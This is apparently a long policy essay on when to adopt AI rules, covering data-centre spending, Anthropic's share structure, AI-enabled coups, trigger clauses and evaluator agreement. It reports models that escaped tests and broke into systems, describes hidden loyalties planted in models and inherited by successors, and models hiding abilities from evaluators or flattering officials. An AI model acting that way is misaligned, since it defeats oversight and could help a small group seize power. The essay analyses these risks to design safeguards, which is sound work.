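Even a government that owes the industry nothing may hesitate to halt a model if the economy would suffer. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The first four companies planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

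The effect on US growth is smaller than one might expect from these sums. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. In an economy that grows 2% a year, these gains equal roughly two and four months of growth. A government that halted a dangerous model in 2026 would not have given up most of the country's prosperity.

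The financial commitments could still make a halt painful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of sales at the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, although sales are growing fast. The suppliers and their lenders have planned on those payments, so they would have good reason to lobby against any rule that slowed Anthropic down, even if they had no opinion about AI safety.

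Dependence on AI in daily use probably matters more in the long run, and it is still limited. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. When Anthropic had to disable two models in June, customers lost a product for 18 days, but most could switch to another. If a single model ran hospital records or payments, and the staff who used to do the work had left, switching it off might endanger people. Officials would then have to weigh the certain harm of switching it off against the uncertain harm of leaving it on.

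Governments can keep companies from becoming too powerful to regulate by requiring essential services to have a fallback, such as a second supplier or enough trained staff, and to practise using it. This would be fairly cheap. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made large banks write plans for their own orderly failure, and frontier developers could write similar plans for a sudden halt. Governments would need to introduce the staffing requirement while people still know how to do the job.

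### How Anthropic's founders kept control

A company's founders can also settle who controls it before outsiders have a say. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, and its shares began trading on November 19. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of shares Anthropic created, four of which give their holders some say over the company.

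| Who | What they decide | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the choice of three of seven directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes the other four directors | No expiry date, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
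| Employees, through Class E shares | Certain limited matters | – |
| The public, through Class A shares | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters | The limit ends if the founders' share lapses |

The votes of Anthropic's founders don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own about a tenth of it. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of that, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic warned investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

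Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust's power grew in stages that Anthropic set out beforehand. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect one of five directors in 2023, and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't stop a release themselves.

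The trust could also lose its power, even though that power has no expiry date. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, but the agreement governing the trust was not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties. Public shareholders can't change it alone, and people who own no shares have no say in it.

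This could be good for safety, because founders who wanted to slow down could ignore impatient investors, but it could equally let them ignore everyone else. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Officials had more influence over OpenAI because it was restructuring a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, California's attorney general obtained an agreement that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A safety committee can also halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Officials get this kind of influence only when a company needs something from the state. Anthropic was never a charity, so it didn't need an attorney general's permission.

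Formal powers can also fail when somebody uses them. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety, but directors acting on such worries would have faced the same pressure. Laws are less vulnerable to this pressure, and a legislature can bind a company regardless of who holds its votes. Share structures therefore don't prevent regulation, but they are a reason not to rely on companies to restrain themselves.

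### Seizing power with fewer people

Anyone who wants to take over a country illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

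A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it would seem to serve its users but would help that person when an opportunity came. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies might later adopt a model that already had it. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself, which would give the group the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might oppose it had much weaker tools.

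Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI is capable enough to do any of this. The last column gives a rough deadline for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | When it becomes hard to add |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order | Officials replaced by obedient machines | Once a leader relies on systems that obey him |
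| A ban on hidden loyalties, with independent audits | A secretly disloyal model | Once the model has helped to train its successors |
| Access to the best models for several independent groups | One group with a monopoly | Once that group is far ahead |
| More than one supplier for military AI | Control of an army through one company | Once the army runs on a single system |

Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup should be in place before there is clear evidence of the threat, because each one needs the agreement of whoever holds power at the time. A leader who already commands obedient AI has no reason to accept limits on it. The danger is probably not immediate. The best models still do much office work below a professional standard, so a coup leader would take an enormous risk by trusting them. Police and armies also need physical force, which AI can't yet supply without people.

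A legislature could write the rules on obedience quickly by adding them to the conditions for government purchases of AI. Audits for hidden loyalties will take longer to develop. Auditors can practise by having one team plant a loyalty in a test model and another try to find it, but a method that finds loyalties planted by amateurs might miss one planted by the developer's best engineers. Full training records would help, and developers have to keep them from the start.

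Even the simple rules are contentious, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon has a point, because a model that refuses orders on its maker's instructions gives the maker some control over the army. Legislators should decide what military AI must refuse, and they should publish the rules, so that neither the company nor the commander decides alone.

### When the government is the danger

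Many arrangements that would restrain AI companies would also strengthen governments, which already have police, prisons and armies. A president who could approve models, see them before anyone else and run them without outside oversight would be closer than any company is now to the monopoly that Davidson and colleagues fear. A single national AI project would concentrate power further, because it would put the best models and the armed forces under the same command.

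An official who can demand reports or suspend a model can seriously harm a company, and can use that threat to get favours from it, but doesn't gain the use of the model. Early access is more dangerous because it lets agencies that review a model before its release use something that nobody else outside the company has. A law should allow them to use the model only for testing, require them to keep logs of what they do with it, and let Congress or an independent inspector read the logs.

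Leaving the government weak wouldn't remove the danger either, because officials who lack narrow powers can stretch broad ones, as they did with export controls in June. Laws granting narrow powers are also easiest to pass while nobody knows which party will hold those powers. Congress changes hands in January 2027 and a Republican will be in the White House until January 2029, so both parties have reason to limit what the other could do.

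## What can be added later, and how to prepare it now

Unlike limits on power, many AI rules can wait, because people can undo the harm done in the meantime and no deadline for adopting them is near. Legislators can also write a rule now that takes effect later, but it will start on time only if the people who must apply it are already in place.

### Rules that lose little by waiting

Detailed technical standards, such as rules on which tests a company runs and how it reports the results, go out of date within months. A regulator that adopts one late can still apply it to the next model. But any standard for what developers must record has to come early.

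Rules for particular sectors, such as insurance or hiring, can usually wait too. Existing laws cover much of the harm, which tends to fall on people courts can identify and compensate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that regulation creates categories and can fix them in place too soon. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims.

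Waiting does harm when businesses can't tell what is legal. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose use grew quickly after the US aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. A sector regulator should therefore act once unclear law is holding back uses that people already want.

The exact division of liability between developers and the companies that deploy their models can also wait, because courts can work it out case by case. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how anyone would separate a fault in a model from a deployer's mistake, and notes that insurers have little history on which to price such risks. Victims mainly need a rule, set in advance, that somebody must pay. For example, a law could let them claim the whole sum from the developer, which could then recover a share from the deployer.

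Some duties may become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They expect AI agents to take over many of these tasks, including running standard safety tests, filing reports and keeping track of new laws. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, also writes of vanishing compliance costs. But an agent can't stand guard at a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait, so the prospect of savings is no reason to postpone those duties.

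### Rules that aim at a stand-in

A law can rarely describe a danger precisely, so it usually names something easier to recognise. A speed limit, for instance, is a stand-in for safe driving. Winter and Bullock call it "governance misspecification" when the stand-in fails to serve the law's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes several cases.

The 1992 US law on home taping required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected digital tape to take over, and the law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Less than six years later, record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player. A court ruled that the law didn't cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive, so the maker owed no royalties.

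Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined driverless cars so broadly that the definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators had to replace the law.

In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so officials had raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the rule stayed in force until 2006.

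Officials had updated that limit often, but it still failed because the speed of a single machine no longer measured what a buyer could do. The same could happen to AI laws that use training compute, so an agency needs the power to change what it measures as well as the limit.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a law's purpose into its text so that courts can interpret unclear terms sensibly. It also recommends regular reviews of whether the rule still works, but acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Rules can still be updated quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the 2022 export limits, the Commerce Department announced a rule in October 2023 that covered the new chips and took effect within a week.

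Detailed definitions are worth postponing when they might be wrong, because a badly drafted threshold can make a law useless. That risk is little reason to delay hiring inspectors, who can learn a new test if the first one is replaced.

### Problems to leave to more capable AI

Some people would leave far more until later because they expect future AI to be better at solving these problems than people are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes less than a decade.

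The argument for waiting has three premises. Many of the problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. The conclusion is that people should work only on alignment now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this reasoning often works. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, extra money for searching for drugs by hand now will help patients only until that AI arrives. But they reject it as a general rule.

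They object to the first premise because some problems will come before superintelligence. For example, a small group could use less capable AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

The argument also holds only if today's solutions will still be available later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people in powerful positions usually stay there for years. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2.

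MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about the third premise are more practical. A superintelligence can help only if the right people can use it and are willing to take its advice. In 2025, US and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A model might also flatter officials instead of correcting them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the second premise largely unchallenged, but events in 2026 suggest it is too simple. The models that broke into other companies' systems were neither aligned enough to be trusted with every problem nor misaligned enough to take over. People may have to govern AI that falls between those extremes for years.

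Later AI could still do much of the work of drafting standards and comparing national laws. Governments can prepare for this cheaply by approving secure models for officials and training staff to use them. They would also need to check the advice, since the companies they regulate would make the models. But a better model can't bring back a concentrated chip industry or make a ruler give up power.

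### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor favour gradual rule-making for a different reason. They accept that AI's effects may be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, but they expect it to change society slowly because companies first have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Governments should therefore have time to respond to what they see.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience by taking measures before harm occurs to limit the damage. They sort these measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge, for example by requiring transparency from developers and hiring technical experts. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth promotes competition, partly through open models. They call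 the first three "no regret" policies, but acknowledge that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They reject nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to monitor more and more people. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could also affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

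Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast has held up well so far. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and agents still fail at most freelance projects. Their views on safety have held up less well. In 2025 they argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, but the models that escaped from tests in 2026 gained access that nobody had given them. OpenAI did stop and redesign its systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected, but only after the damage had been done.

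In May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argued that slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't hold back an attacker, who has no organisation to reform first. The paper also conceded that governments had done little to build resilience. Its proposals include AI-assisted security tests for schools and hospitals and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

They still oppose strict controls on models, partly because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. But that short gap also means resilience has to be built in advance. If attackers can freely download a model with a new hacking ability six months after the ability first appears, hospitals need money and staff before it appears.

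Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what would change their minds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI. In November they helped found a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced in their first test of open-ended research.

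People who expect slow change and people who expect an explosion therefore agree on what to watch. They could also agree now on rules that would take effect only if an explosion began.

### Four ways to write a rule in advance

A trigger clause is a provision already in law that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that promises of this kind impose little burden until the condition is met, apart from designing and running the tests. The table compares trigger clauses with three related tools.

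| Tool | Best use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger clause | Costly safeguards that nobody needs yet | Nobody declares that the condition has been met |
| Definition that an agency can update | Thresholds that go out of date | The agency updates the number but not the measure |
| Expiry date | Emergency powers, and restrictions that may prove unnecessary | The rule lapses while people still need it |
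| Duty that starts once AI can do the compliance work | Reports and routine tests | The danger arrives before the software |

A new California bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Quarterly adjustments would suit the pace of AI development better than FRONTIER's review every two years, but somebody would still have to decide which computing counts as self-improvement.

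The International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI rules to have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. Expiry dates favour a rule's opponents, who win if legislators do nothing. An expiry date would be useful for an emergency power to halt a model, since officials should have to justify keeping that power, but it would damage an inspectorate, whose best staff might leave as the date approached.

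O'Keefe and Frazier propose the fourth tool, using the example of a law that would penalise exporting the weights of a model that could substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that software could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, at a cost of at most $10,000 per model. This condition would ensure that small companies never face a duty they couldn't afford.

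Even software that accurate would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If two models in 1,000 were dangerous, it would probably flag both, along with about ten harmless ones, so experts would have to check every alarm. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that the dangerous ability could arrive before the software. A law could limit this risk by setting a date by which its requirements would take effect even if the software wasn't ready. For safeguards against irreversible harm, it would be better not to wait for the software.

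Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that a planned bill by Representative Ro Khanna would instead ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed. Companies would bear the burden of delay, so they would have a strong interest in getting the safeguards finished. The ban would also give great power to whoever decides that the safeguards are good enough.

### Who measures, declares and overrides

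A trigger clause has to specify who measures the condition, who declares that it has been met, and who can override the declaration. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would assign the measurement to evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

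The draft's condition is harder to apply. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No test can measure such a risk directly, so the company and the government could argue about it while the danger grew. A condition such as "the model took over a defended network in at least half of its attempts" would leave less to argue about, although it might miss other dangers.

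The official who declares the condition met shouldn't be able to block the rule by doing nothing. A law could give the agency head 14 days to accept or reject the evaluators' findings in writing, and start the duty automatically if the agency head doesn't answer. A court could then suspend the duty if the evidence was poor, and the legislature could always repeal it. If a president could also suspend it, the suspension should be public and expire within weeks. Companies should have a right to be heard, but not a veto.

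### Automated AI research as a condition

Automated AI research is an attractive condition for a trigger clause because it could bring every other threshold closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the automation of 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour as the start of an intelligence explosion. But whether this point has been reached depends on how people measure automation. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) collects several measures from 2026.

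| Measure | Latest figure | Past 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that its models write | More than 80% | Yes |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI leads | 26% | No |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks | About twice the historical rate since October 2025 | Not a share |

The first measure would set off the trigger too early, because AI can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to build. The second is closer to the real concern, but it relies on ratings by the company's own models. The share is also rising quickly. If it kept gaining about 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technology often does, it may already have passed 50% in October 2026.

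Outsiders can check the third measure more easily. METR found the speed-up and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. But an acceleration shows up in the results only after it has begun.

Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement more strictly, as AI proposing, making, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. A company could stay below that threshold by having an employee click to approve each change. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would already count, and doubts that a ban could work without a clear definition. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* also tries to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

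Automated AI research is therefore too vague to serve as a single yes-or-no condition, but the condition could be split into stages. If AI led a quarter of a developer's research, or the developer's models improved at twice the usual rate, the developer would have to report monthly and give evaluators its internal logs. Limits on the research itself would start at a higher stage. By the figures above, Anthropic has already reached the first stage.

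Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests requiring developers to wait before they use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Regulators would not need to measure how much of the research AI was doing, because the wait would apply to every new frontier model. Evaluators could use the time for tests, but only if they already had access.

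### How many evaluators have to agree

Tests can be wrong, so a trigger clause should also specify what happens when evaluators disagree. Suppose three evaluators test a model independently. Each has a 20% chance of missing a real crossing and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when no crossing has occurred.

If one alarm is enough to trigger the rule, a crossing goes unnoticed only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If two have to agree, the figures are

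missed crossings = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

false alarms = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

| Alarms needed | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 49% | 0.01% |

Whether to act on one alarm or wait for two depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, acting on one alarm is better when a missed crossing would do more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Unnecessary monitoring does little harm, so one alarm should be enough to start it. Halting a model unnecessarily does much more, so a law could require two alarms for that, unless a missed crossing could be catastrophic.

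Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With four independent rounds a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if one evaluator can set off the trigger, but only 3% if two must agree. Companies and officials might start to ignore a rule that produced a false alarm about every other year.

All these figures hold only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Evaluators who use the same tests probably won't, because a model that hides its ability from one will probably hide it from the others. Suppose a model hides its ability from every evaluator in 10% of real crossings, and that in the rest each evaluator independently misses about 11%. Each still misses 20% overall, but the chance that all three miss a crossing rises from 0.8% to about 10%. Adding more evaluators who use the same tests can't bring it below 10%.

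A shared source of money can have a similar effect. Lorica points to the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them. All three agencies wanted the banks' business, so their ratings were not independent. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. The public body should also assign the evaluators different methods, so that one tests the model's abilities, another examines records of its ordinary use, and the third tracks how much computing power AI agents use for research.
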